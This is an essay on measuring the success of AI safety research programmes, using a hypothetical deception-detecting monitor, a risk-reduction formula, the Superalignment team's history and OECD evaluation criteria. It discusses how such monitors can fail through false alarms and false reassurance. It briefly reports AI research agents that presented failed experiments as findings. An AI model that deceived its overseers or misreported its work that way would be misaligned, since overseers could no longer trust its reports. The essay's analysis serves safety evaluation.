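# Measuring the success of AI safety research programmes beyond cost, schedule and output quality

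## Safety research programmes and the cost, time and quality test

An AI safety research programme is an organised body of research meant to make harm from AI systems less likely or less severe. Some of the work concerns how developers train their models, some tests models for dangerous abilities, and some produces tools for monitoring a model while it runs. A large part is called alignment research, which the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes as the study of how to build AI that does what people intend and stays under human control.

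When a programme ends, its funders can usually find out what it cost, when it delivered, and roughly how good the work was. These criteria, which project managers call the iron triangle, are a sensible test of how well a team ran its work. But a safety programme exists to change something outside the team, and it can meet all three criteria without doing so.

### Who runs the programmes

Laboratories that build AI systems study the safety of their own models and also fund outside research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for outside work, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the lab's Tinker service. Governments also have institutes for safety research. Britain's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a fund of about £27 million whose first grants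 went to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund receives money from companies, public bodies and philanthropies, and gives researchers up to £1 million.

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists it at $400 million across 226 grants in 2025, with $1 billion expected in 2026. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited bids for anything from a few computing credits to the seed funding of a new organisation. Much of the research happens in non-profits. One of them, Resolution, has a grant of $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Those conditions concern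 the inputs to research, which is reasonable for a young organisation with few results to judge, but they also show how much easier it is to write a funding condition about staff and computers than about safety.

A project is a piece of work with a start, an end and a defined product. A programme is a group of related projects that serve one aim which none of them could reach alone. A portfolio is everything an organisation has chosen to fund from one budget, whether or not the work is related. For example, *Funded projects*, from the British research agency ARIA, lists research teams within a programme called Safeguarded AI. That programme and another, Scaling Trust, belong to a wider area of funding.

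Failure means something different for projects, programmes and portfolios. A project that shows a method cannot work has failed to deliver the method, but it may have saved its programme two years. A portfolio manager who backs risky research expects most of it to fail. *From hypothesis to evidence* (Eggleton, Dacre and colleagues) reports that scholars now use separate success criteria for projects, programmes and portfolios, whereas the older literature judged all three by cost, time and quality.

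### The monitor programme

The monitor programme is a hypothetical case for comparing the measures. A non-profit laboratory runs it for three years on $12 million from a single philanthropic funder. The programme produces a tool that detects deliberate deception from a language model's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes between reading a text and producing an answer. A model deceives deliberately when it gives a false or misleading answer although it holds the information for a true one; honest mistakes do not count. The tool scores each answer and sends those with high scores to a human reviewer.

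The programme is meant to prevent the damage that could follow if a developer puts a deceptive model to serious use and the people overseeing it do not notice the deception. The work has three parts: collecting examples of deceptive and honest answers, building the detector, and testing it on three model families that the team did not use to build it. One manager could run all this as a single large project, and the calculations would be the same whether it was called a project or a programme.

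### The iron triangle

The drawing comes from Martin Barnes, a British civil engineer. In 1969 he designed a course called "Time and Money in Contract Control", which taught people to manage costs and schedules together. As Barnes (2006) recalls in *How It All Began*, he pointed out on one of these courses that a manager also had to deliver what the contract specified. He sketched a triangle with time, cost and quality at its corners, and moved a coin around it on the overhead projector to show the trade-offs between the three.

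Barnes gave another account in 2012, which APM, the British professional body for project managers, quoted in its tribute to him. He recalled that on the sites where he started out, cost engineers looked after the money and planning engineers looked after the time, but nobody had the job of making sure that the product was "the useful or valuable thing that the client wanted". The two accounts, both given decades after the events, do not quite match. A product can meet its specification exactly and still be of no use to the client, but common usage settled on meeting the specification. The British Standard of 1996 defined project management by objectives achieved on time and to the *specified* cost, quality and performance. David Shannon, a friend of Barnes, commented under the tribute that Barnes later rejected the word "quality" in favour of "performance".

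The cost, time and quality criteria may be older than the triangle used to depict them. Atkinson (1999), in *Project management*, found them in a definition by R. P. Olsen that drew on views from the 1950s. The criteria have also lasted in project management research. Pollack, Helm and Adler (2018), in *What is the Iron Triangle, and how has it changed?*, searched 109,804 research records from 1970 to 2015 and found that time, cost and quality had significantly stronger links with one another than with alternatives such as scope or performance. Researchers still dispute the place of quality among the three.

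To measure the cost corner, a manager compares spending with the budget. For time, she compares the dates on which the team reached its milestones with the dates in the schedule. For quality, she checks the product against the specification, by acceptance tests, counts of defects or inspection. Cost and time mislead when she reads them separately, since a team that has spent half its money may have done a third of its work. Managers therefore combine them in a method called earned value, which needs three numbers at any date:

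- planned value: the budgeted cost of the work that should be complete by now;
- earned value: the budgeted cost of the work that is in fact complete;
- actual cost: what the team has spent on that work.

The monitor programme's plan called for $6.0 million of work by month 18 (all figures are invented). At that point, the team has completed work budgeted at $5.4 million and has spent $6.3 million on it. Earned value divided by actual cost is 5.4 / 6.3, or about 0.86, so each dollar has bought 86 cents' worth of planned work. Earned value divided by planned value is 5.4 / 6.0, or 0.9, so the team has completed 10% less work than planned. If costs continue at this rate, the whole programme, budgeted at $12.0 million, will cost 12.0 × 6.3 / 5.4 = $14.0 million.

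The manager learns this with eighteen months left, and can act on it. Suppose she and the funder agree to drop one of the three model families from the tests. This removes $1.8 million of planned work and lowers the forecast to 10.2 × 6.3 / 5.4 = $11.9 million. Barnes's coin has moved towards cost and away from quality, and both sides know what they gave up. *Beyond the iron triangle* (Bronte-Stewart, 2015) lists helping people discuss compromises like this one among the triangle's merits.

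The cost, time and quality test also makes people accountable. A funder with sixty grants cannot follow the science of every one, but can ask any team that overspends to explain why. Sometimes meeting a date or a budget is itself the objective. Atkinson's example is a project for the millennium, which had to be ready on the day. A safety test that a developer needs before releasing a model has a similar deadline.

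### Two guesses and a phenomenon

Atkinson objects to defining success by these controls. He points out that the budget and deadline are guesses planners make at the start, when they know least about the project. He calls quality a phenomenon that emerges from the attitudes and beliefs of the people involved, which often change during the project.

Cavarec (2012), in *Revisiting the definition of project success*, collects several reasons why cost and time estimates go wrong, drawing on research by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky, Bent Flyvbjerg and others. People underestimate how long a task will take even when similar tasks have overrun before (the planning fallacy). They also adjust too little from the first figure they are given or come up with. Some planners deliberately lower their figures to make a project look cheap and win approval. In each case the overrun reflects the forecast at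 least as much as the work, so a team can fail the test because its budget was optimistic or pass because it was padded.

This is a bigger problem for research than for construction. An engineer planning a motorway knows that one can be built, but nobody can know at the start whether a model's activations carry a usable sign of deception, because the research is meant to find that out. Resolution says it will use its grant to speed progress towards more trustworthy alignment *or* to find evidence of why alignment is hard. It would be difficult to write a specification in advance that both results could meet.

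Atkinson would keep the triangle of cost, time and quality but add the worth of the finished system and its benefits to the organisation and to others. He borrows a distinction between errors of commission, or doing something wrongly, and errors of omission, or leaving something out. He considers judging a project by cost, time and quality alone an error of omission, because the criteria are sound but incomplete. His objection is persuasive up to a point, but it rests on argument and a reading of earlier literature, and he offers no data showing that projects judged more broadly turn out better.

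### Good management and success

This criticism depends on a distinction A. de Wit drew in 1988 between *project management success*, which concerns how well the team ran the work, and *project success*, which concerns whether the work achieved its purpose. According to Atkinson, de Wit also observed that when managers use costs as a control, they are measuring progress rather than success.

Either kind of success can occur without the other. *The four-level project success framework* (Howsawi, Eager and colleagues, 2014) gives two standard examples. The Sydney Opera House ran far over its budget and schedule but became one of the best-known buildings in the world. The F-20 fighter aircraft met its cost, time and quality targets, but its makers sold none.

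Later writers disagree about what de Wit meant by the broader term, project success. Howsawi and colleagues take it to mean the success of the product, so the F-20 passes because it was a fine aircraft, and they conclude that de Wit's scheme needs a further level for business results. Eggleton and colleagues take it to mean success against the project's overall objectives, so the F-20 fails because the objective was to sell aircraft, which it did not do. A programme to build a deception monitor would succeed under the first reading as soon as the monitor worked accurately, but under the second only when deceptive models did less damage. The second reading suits safety research better, because people fund a monitor in order to reduce that damage.

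Holding a programme manager responsible for the objective alone would be unfair, because she controls her budget and has a good deal of influence over her product, but has little over what an AI company does two years later. She would also learn nothing from that judgement until it was too late to change course. De Wit's two kinds of success therefore require separate judgements of the team and the investment.

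### What "quality" means in research

Unlike a motorway, most research papers have no specification, so funders tend to judge their quality by signs that other researchers think well of the work. One sign is acceptance at a selective conference or journal, where a few reviewers judge whether a paper is new, sound and clear. Another is the citation count, the number of later papers that refer to it. Funders may also ask a panel of experts to assess the work. A stricter test is replication, in which an independent team repeats the experiment to see whether it gets the same result.

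These signs are useful. A safety tool based on a false result is worse than no tool, because people may rely on it, and replication is the best protection against that. But all of these signs describe the paper, not its effect on the world. If a second team confirms that the monitor catches nine in ten deceptive answers on a given set of tests, the claim about those tests becomes more secure, but this alone does not change what the companies that might use the monitor do. Citations come closest to showing an effect, because they record a response to the work, though that response is usually another researcher's paper.

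### From output to risk

An *output* is what a programme produces directly, such as a paper, a dataset, a trained researcher or a tool like the monitor. An *outcome* is a change in what other people do because of an output, such as a developer starting to run the monitor on its models. Organisations often include both in their plans. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, an announcement by a non-profit laboratory, sets two kinds of aim for 2028: three to five major technical breakthroughs, which are outputs, and influence on the adoption of safety standards by leading AI companies, which is an outcome.

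*Risk reduction* is the fall in the probability or severity of a specified harm, compared with what would have happened without the programme. Write p for the probability of the harm and s for its severity, with the subscript 0 for the world without the programme and 1 for the world with it. Then

risk reduction = (p₀ × s₀) − (p₁ × s₁).

For the monitor programme, p might be the chance that a deceptive model causes serious damage in a given year. Adopting the monitor lowers p only if it works on the models in use and somebody acts on its warnings.

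The subscript 0 stands for the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the programme. Readers can easily confuse this with the state of things before the programme began. If another laboratory would have released an equally good monitor a year later, the monitor programme's contribution is one year of protection, however long developers use its tool. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every figure for risk reduction contains an estimate.

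Because the objective is hard to measure, evaluators use a *proxy measure*, something measurable that stands in for it. For example, the share of deceptive answers that the monitor catches in the laboratory is a proxy for the share it would catch in real use. The proxy is good to the extent that the two shares rise and fall together. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for the next generation of models.

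### The monitor programme's final figures

At the end of three years the manager sends her funder a report on cost, time and quality. With invented figures, it would contain something like this:

| Corner | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $12.0 million | $11.9 million |
| Time | Delivery by month 36 | Delivery in month 35 |
| Quality: the tool | Catches 90% of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones, on two model families (originally three) | Catches 93%, with false alarms on 1% |
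| Quality: the research | Two papers at leading conferences | Three papers, 120 citations, one independent replication |

This is a success by de Wit's standard for management, and the funder has good reason to trust the team with money again. The mid-course cut is also on record, so a careful reader can see that nobody tested the tool on the third family of models. The figures cover spending, dates and two kinds of output. To learn whether any developer runs the monitor, or would have had a similar one anyway, the funder needs different evidence, most of which does not yet exist in month 36.

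## Why a well-delivered programme can leave risk unchanged

In month 36 the monitor programme's funder knows that the tool exists and that it works on two model families. Before it lowers any risk, a developer has to install it, reviewers have to act on its warnings, and it has to keep working on models that companies build later. The deception it looks for must also be a real source of damage, and the tool must add something to what other laboratories would have produced. One formula combines these conditions:

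reduction = R × a × e × (1 − c) − x

- R is the risk through the pathway that the programme addresses. For the monitor, this is the probability that a deceptive model causes serious damage over a stated period because its overseers do not notice the deception.
- a is the probability that developers adopt the result.
- e is the share of R that the result removes if developers adopt it.
- c is the probability that an equivalent result would have arrived anyway.
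- x is any risk that the work itself adds.

If the harm is equally severe either way, risk reduction is the risk without the programme minus the risk with it. With the programme, the remaining risk is R × (1 − a × e) + x. Without it, an equivalent tool appears with probability c. If developers would take up that tool just as readily, the remaining risk is R × (1 − c × a × e). Subtracting the first risk from the second gives the formula.

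Because R, a, e and (1 − c) are multiplied together, the benefit is zero if any of them is zero. The formula assumes that the team has delivered something, so anyone judging a proposal also has to multiply the benefit by the chance that the research succeeds.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) advises researchers to choose problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance, defined as the amount of risk reduced if the work makes substantial progress, roughly covers R and e. Neglectedness resembles (1 − c), and tractability concerns the chance of getting a result. The paper treats adoption separately, as a matter of making safety features cheaper and more useful to the people who will later decide whether to include them.

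### How each term can fail

R is small when a programme addresses the wrong threat. A deception monitor does nothing about a model that makes an honest mistake, or about a person who uses a truthful model to commit crimes. Hendrycks and Mazeika list eight speculative hazards, including deception, weaponisation and the erosion of human skills. A team has to choose among such hazards years before anyone knows which will do the most damage, and if it chooses poorly, even excellent work may do little to reduce risk.

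A developer may not adopt the monitor because it slows down each answer, somebody has to pay the reviewers, and the engineers may have more urgent work. The monitor also needs access to the model's internal activations, so a company that rents a model over the internet depends on its supplier to run it.

The value of e can be far lower than the monitor's laboratory catch rate of 93%. Suppose, with invented figures, that the monitor catches 60% of deceptive answers from the next generation of models, reviewers recognise 60% of those as deception, and they step in soon enough in 70% of the cases they recognise. Then e is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.25. Reviewers may miss so many because of false alarms. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 100 deceptive ones. Even at its laboratory rates, the monitor would flag 93 of these along with about 10,000 honest answers, so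 fewer than one warning in a hundred would be correct.

A programme can deliver good research and leave risk almost unchanged if another team would soon have produced the same result. A popular problem attracts several teams, and the first to publish may be only a few months ahead of the next. Funders can overlook this because the paper looks the same whether or not another team was close.

The last term, x, covers harm from the work itself. Hendrycks and Mazeika use *capabilities externalities* to mean gains in a model's general ability that are a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. One of their examples is truthfulness. A developer can make a model more truthful partly by making it more accurate, which also makes it more capable. Since greater capability can help or harm safety, they ask researchers to measure both effects. The same overlap is a problem for safety benchmarks whose scores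 rise with capability.

False reassurance also adds risk, because a developer that trusts the monitor may release a model it would otherwise have held back, or dismiss the staff who used to read the answers. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that safety work will lead companies to deploy models earlier. They replied that many companies still lacked any credible safety effort, but warned the field to guard against a false sense of security later.

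### Two versions of the monitor programme

Two versions of the programme, again with invented figures, both have R = 2% over the three years after the planned delivery date, e = 0.25, c = 0.5 and x = 0.

Version A is the programme described in the manager's final report. It finished slightly early and under budget, but developers find the tool awkward to install, and the probability of adoption is 0.3. In version B, the manager sends engineers to work alongside two developers midway through the programme. The engineers discover that the tool is too slow for everyday use, and the team rebuilds it. The rebuild puts the programme eight months behind schedule and over budget, but it raises the probability of adoption to 0.8.

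| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (plan: $12.0 million) | $11.9 million | $14.5 million |
| Delivery (plan: month 36) | Month 35 | Month 44 |
| Probability of adoption | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Calculation | 2% × 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.5 | 2% × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 |
| Risk reduction | 0.075 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |

Version B removes almost 2.7 times as much risk as version A, although version A does better on cost and time. A funder who saw only the first two rows of the table would therefore pick the wrong version. Overruns do not in themselves lead to adoption, and many late projects produce things that nobody uses.

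Both reductions are small compared with the original 2%, partly because the tool removes only a quarter of the risk where developers use it and the programme gets credit for only half of that. Better reviewing would raise e and might be worth more than another year of research on the detector. Estimating the terms for a real programme is a separate problem, and every method involves judgement.

### What the formula hides

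The formula treats adoption and effectiveness as separate numbers, but they may depend on each other. For example, two developers might each account for half of R. The careful one adopts the monitor with probability 0.5, but its existing checks are so good that the tool removes only 10% of its risk. The careless one adopts with probability 0.1, but the tool would remove 40% of its risk. The averages are a = 0.3 and e = 0.25, as in version A, but the true reduction is (1% × 0.5 × 0.1 + 1% × 0.1 × 0.4) × 0.5, or 0.045 percentage points, which is 40% less than version A's figure. Using averages overstates the reduction whenever the developers most likely to adopt a tool are the ones whose risk it reduces least.

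Adoption can also affect x. Developers can trust a tool too much only if they use it, so wide adoption increases the danger of false reassurance along with the benefit.

The term (1 − c) is also correct only if developers would have taken up a rival's tool as readily as this one. Suppose that a rival laboratory had a 50% chance of producing a monitor with an adoption probability of 0.8, and that it abandons the work when version A appears. The average probability of adoption would have been 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 without the programme, but is 0.3 with it. Version A therefore raises the risk by 2% × 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.05 percentage points, despite arriving early and under budget.

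Pathways also interact. Two monitors that each remove a quarter of the same risk will together remove about 44% if they miss different cases independently, but only 25% if they miss the same ones. A funder therefore cannot estimate its total effect by adding up the reductions claimed for each grant. A developer that blocks one route to harm may also leave others open, or shift work to a system that nobody monitors.

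Hendrycks and Mazeika object to requiring a direct link from research to a particular failure. They argue that accidents in complex systems have many causes that feed back on one another, and that a straight chain from cause to harm leaves out diffuse influences such as safety culture, competitive pressure and the resources of safety teams. This is a serious objection to using the formula for a programme that trains researchers or changes professional norms, since its effects spread over many pathways. The objection is weaker for a tool with one intended use, such as the monitor. Its funder can name the pathway, and if she cannot say who would use the tool to block it, the grant may leave the risk unchanged.

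### Evidence from software and automated research

Software development offers unusually good data on what happens between making something and people using it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many developers who now appear not to use AI may be using it privately.

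Commits (recorded bundles of code changes) rose by 180% with the full set of tools, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. The paper attributes the smaller gains at later stages to the human work they require, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of AI tools and human effort. A value this far below one means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers.

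Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's account of the research for MIT Sloan, also reports that downloads and user reviews did not rise with the number of releases. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need more time to find them. The data cannot separate these explanations.

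The study's comparison of releases with use is the useful one for safety research, as it corresponds to the step from output to adoption. It shows that a large increase in production can leave total use unchanged, even when nothing has gone wrong with the production itself. It does not give a value of *a* for safety tools, because a deception monitor has a handful of possible customers, whom the team can contact directly, whereas a new phone application competes for the attention of millions. The study also does not measure harm, and it leaves out software that companies use only internally, as a developer would use a monitor.

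Research has a similar gap between completing the work and learning something. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. One question, from a team that included researchers at the AI Security Institute, was how to control the personas that language models take on. The other was how to detect when data differ from those a model has learned to handle. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the underlying model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

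The runs went fairly well as project delivery. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faults in their computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, using less than half of the model credit. Human helpers had to fix one software fault, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after weak tests on small datasets and presented the failures as findings. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing it.

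Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions in five runs, and they plan to repeat the exercise with more papers and newer models. Their graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers. The failures also came at an earlier stage than those in the formula, because the agents did not produce a result good enough for anyone to adopt. The study therefore doesn't show whether sound safety research reduces risk. But it gives funders a reason to distrust counts of experiments and manuscripts, which become easier to produce as agents take over the engineering, while a good answer to the research question may remain as rare as before.

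### OpenAI's Superalignment team

The best-known safety programme with public targets was OpenAI's. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. OpenAI set a four-year deadline and committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July.

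These targets concern time and resources, though the second differs from a normal budget because OpenAI promised to commit at least a certain amount, not to stay under a limit. The announcement also included a test of the result in a footnote, which said that a solution would have to come with evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. That is more than many programmes offer, but persuading researchers does not by itself change how companies build and use AI.

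The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other, and the company told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. *Fortune*'s *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, according to six unnamed people familiar with its work. Managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* later relayed a *New Yorker* investigation in which four employees put the team's share at one to two per cent.

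Even a target that is a single number can't be used to hold anyone to account without an agreed way to calculate it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. On the last reading, nobody could have proved a breach before the fourth year began in July 2026.

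The promise also became broader. In response to questions from five US senators, OpenAI said it still intended to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described this as a commitment to safety efforts across the entire company, in a post that NDTV reproduced. His description is partly consistent with the original announcement, in which OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligence, which is narrower than safety in general.

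Closing the team did not necessarily increase the risk. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reported that OpenAI had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation. People who work next to the builders of a model may find it easier to get their methods adopted, which would raise *a*. But nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left by August 2024, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher cited in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). The effect on risk depends on what the researchers who stayed changed and on what those who left did elsewhere.

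Superalignment is a poor example of a well-delivered programme that achieved nothing, because it closed three years early and, according to Leike, was sometimes short of computing power. But even if OpenAI had met the programme's headline targets, they would have been a weak guide to its success. The team could have used all the promised chips until July 2027 without producing a method that worked on the systems it was worried about.

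### When a late result is worth little

The comparison of versions A and B arguably treats the late programme, B, too favourably. R covers the three years after the planned delivery date, but B arrives eight months late. If the risk is spread evenly over the three years, B protects developers for 28 of the 36 months and reduces the risk by about 0.156 percentage points instead of 0.2. B also costs $2.6 million more than A, money the funder could have spent on other work.

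Missing a decision can reduce a programme's effect on risk much more than delay alone. Suppose developers choose their monitoring system for the next generation of models on a fixed date and will not reopen the choice. If that date might fall before month 44, B's expected risk reduction shrinks in proportion to the chance of missing it. It falls below A's when that chance passes about 52%, and to zero if B is certain to miss the date.

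Such dates are likely in safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. They add that a safety feature can be impossible to fit late in the design, so the developer may deploy the system without it. Delay also gives rivals time to supply the same result, which raises c.

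This helps explain OpenAI's four-year deadline. The company said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, so a solution in the 2030s might come too late to make it safe. That deadline is part of the objective, unlike a date chosen only to complete a proposal. Version B's manager could reasonably miss month 36 to make her tool usable, but she would first need to find out when the developers were going to choose.

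## Broader definitions of project success

Version A of the monitor programme does better on cost and time, although version B removes more risk. Since the 1990s, researchers in project management and foreign aid have proposed definitions of success that also cover what happens after delivery. An evaluator using most of these definitions would find that few developers use version A. But the researchers had mainly information systems, commercial products and aid projects in mind, whose benefits are usually visible to somebody, whereas the monitor's benefit is damage that does not occur.

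### Success after delivery

Atkinson called his extension of the iron triangle the Square Route. The triangle is one corner of a square, and criteria that earlier writers had suggested for the period after delivery make up the other three:

- the system: whether the product is reliable, valid and easy to maintain, and whether people use it;
- benefits to the organisation: greater efficiency, higher profits, learning, and progress towards strategic goals;
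- benefits to the wider community: satisfied users, social and environmental effects, professional learning, profits for contractors, and effects on the local economy.

Atkinson wrote about information systems, so the system corner applies to the monitor with little change. Version A does badly on that criterion because few developers use it. Maintenance matters too, since somebody may have to retrain the detector whenever a developer releases a new model.

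The organisational corner is harder to apply. A company that commissions an accounting system pays for it, uses it and gets the benefit. With the monitor, a philanthropist pays, a laboratory builds the tool, developers use it, and the public gets much of the protection. The laboratory could gain staff, prestige and further grants without reducing the risk.

Shenhar, Levy and Dvir (1997), in *Mapping the dimensions of project success*, also proposed four dimensions. As Atkinson summarises their study of 127 projects, each dimension has its own date:

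- efficiency, which a manager can measure by delivery;
- impact on the customer, a couple of weeks after the product goes into use;
- business success, after one to two years;
- preparing for the future, meaning longer-term gains to the organisation, after four to five years.

If a developer installed version A when it was delivered in month 35, the funder could judge business success between months 47 and 59, and preparation for the future between months 83 and 95. But she probably has to decide on a follow-up grant around month 36, when she has the efficiency figures and perhaps first impressions from users.

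Business success also needs a substitute. A car maker can count its sales after two years, but the corresponding result for the monitor is a reduction in risk. This is hard to measure over two years, because a rare kind of damage might not occur in that time even without the tool. Preparing for the future is easier to apply to safety research, since the monitor programme leaves behind trained researchers and a collection of deceptive answers that other laboratories can use. A company would not normally want to equip its competitors, but a safety funder should count that as a success.

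Zwikael and Meredith (2020), as summarised by Williams, instead divide success by who is responsible for it. They judge the project manager against the plan, the project's owner against the business case, and the funder against the return on the investment. The monitor programme has a manager and a funder but no owner, because nobody at a developer has promised to get any benefit from the tool. Before approving the grant, the funder could ask which developer's head of safety will be the owner, and treat the lack of a name as a warning that developers may not adopt the tool.

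Mosaic Projects' *Achieving Real Project Success* describes a survey of 36 Australian companies by Graeme Thomas and Walter Fernández. They concluded that management, technical and business success can vary independently, as happened with the F-20. They also found that defining success early helped projects to achieve it, though 36 companies is a small sample for either conclusion.

### The Tesseract and its test

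Ika and Pinto (2022), in *The “re-meaning” of project success*, added society at large and disagreement between stakeholders, the people and groups with an interest in a project. Their model has four dimensions, hence its nickname, the Tesseract, after the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube:

- project plan success, which is close to the iron triangle;
- business case success, or whether the project brings the expected benefits;
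- green efficacy, which concerns sustainability and arises from the worry that a commercially successful project may have unintended effects on society;
- a shared feeling among the key stakeholders that the project succeeded.

The iron triangle leaves out the false reassurance that the monitor might give, but green efficacy, read broadly, could cover it. The shared feeling is more of a problem, because different groups want different things. Eggleton and colleagues hypothesise that managers would put the plan first, owners the business case and society green efficacy, and that society would rank the plan last.

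The same researchers tested whether people who run projects think about success along these lines. In the winter of 2020–21 they surveyed practitioners, mostly in Britain and reached mainly through APM. About 1,010 people gave usable answers on 14 possible components of success. The researchers then used exploratory factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers tend to rise and fall together, without anyone specifying the groups in advance.

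They found four groups, or factors. The numbers below are loadings, which show how strongly each item is tied to its factor.

| Factor | Items and loadings |
|---|---|
| Project constraints | Budget 0.76, time 0.67, stakeholder satisfaction 0.59, safety 0.48, scope 0.44 |
| Benefits to the organisation and its suppliers | Short-term benefits 0.68, team satisfaction 0.61, staff retention 0.60, long-term benefits 0.53, supplier satisfaction 0.53 |
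| Benefits to society | Public satisfaction 0.79, social benefits 0.76 |
| Benefits to customers and users | Customer satisfaction 0.83, user benefits 0.57 |

Eggleton and colleagues kept every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. An eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the answers a factor accounts for, on a scale where each item contributes 1. Four factors met this threshold, with eigenvalues from 3.90 down to 1.01, so the fourth barely met it. The four eigenvalues add up to 7.38 out of a total of 14, so together the factors account for about 53% of the variation.

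The study concludes that these factors support the Tesseract. They show that practitioners separate project constraints from wider benefits, but they match Ika and Pinto's dimensions only loosely. Stakeholder satisfaction, the item closest to Ika and Pinto's "shared feeling" dimension, was grouped with budget and time. Items about customers and users formed a separate group, as in Shenhar's scheme. Answers about customer satisfaction and stakeholder satisfaction had a correlation of −0.02, so practitioners apparently regarded them as different things.

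The survey shows how practitioners group criteria, but it cannot show that meeting the criteria leads to benefits, because the researchers compared opinions with one another rather than with project results. It also does not test the hypothesis about rankings, because the researchers did not survey owners, the public and other stakeholders as separate groups.

The table groups safety with budget and time, perhaps because practitioners see it as a condition on how they carry out the work. APM's 1995 definition of project management, which Atkinson quotes, likewise requires managers to achieve the objectives "safely". This use of the word could mislead in AI safety research, where safety is the objective. A programme could score full marks for safety in APM's sense because nobody was hurt during the work, even if it did nothing to make AI safer.

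### Six questions from foreign aid

Aid agencies have long paid for work whose final beneficiaries are far from the people spending the money. In 1991 a committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, set out five criteria for evaluating aid. It revised them and added coherence in OECD's *Evaluation Criteria* (2019). An evaluator could apply them to the monitor as follows:

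| Criterion | General question | Question about the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Is the work doing the right things? | Is undetected deception a serious source of harm, and will it remain one as models change? |
| Coherence | How well does it fit with other work? | Do rival monitors or the developers' own checks already do this job? |
| Effectiveness | Is it achieving its objectives? | Do developers run the tool, and do reviewers stop the deception it finds? |
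| Efficiency | Does it make good use of resources? | Could the same money have produced a usable tool sooner? |
| Impact | What broader difference does it make? | Has the risk of damage fallen, and has the tool led anyone to take new risks? |
| Sustainability | Do the benefits last? | Does the detector work on later models, and who maintains it after the grant ends? |

Sustainability here means that benefits endure, whereas in the Tesseract it has an environmental sense.

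Answering these questions would provide evidence on every term in the formula for risk reduction. Relevance concerns R, the size of the risk. Effectiveness concerns adoption and the share of the risk that the tool removes. Coherence helps estimate c, the chance that an equivalent tool would have arrived anyway, because the OECD's definition covers whether work adds value and avoids duplicating other efforts. But an evaluator who checks only for existing monitors will miss one that a rival would have released next year.

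The criteria have no weights and no formula for a total score. The OECD considers this flexibility important and warns evaluators not to apply the criteria mechanically, after a consultation found that people tended to cover too many of them. A funder using the table to compare two proposals would have to decide whether strong relevance made up for weak sustainability.

OECD's *Understanding the six criteria* also addresses whose needs count. One example is a project to strengthen a national audit office, which may eventually improve health and education by making public spending more reliable. The OECD would treat the audit staff as the primary beneficiaries when judging relevance, and consider the eventual beneficiaries when assessing effectiveness and impact. For the monitor, the primary beneficiaries would be the developers' engineers and reviewers. An evaluator can ask them whether the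 tool meets a need, but needs other evidence to determine whether it protects anyone.

Local and wider needs may conflict. In another of the OECD's examples, the world may want to vaccinate the last region where polio still spreads, while people there would rather have clean water. An evaluator who interviewed only local people might rate the vaccination low, and one who consulted only global health officials might never learn that local people wanted clean water more.

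### Value "worth the effort and expense"

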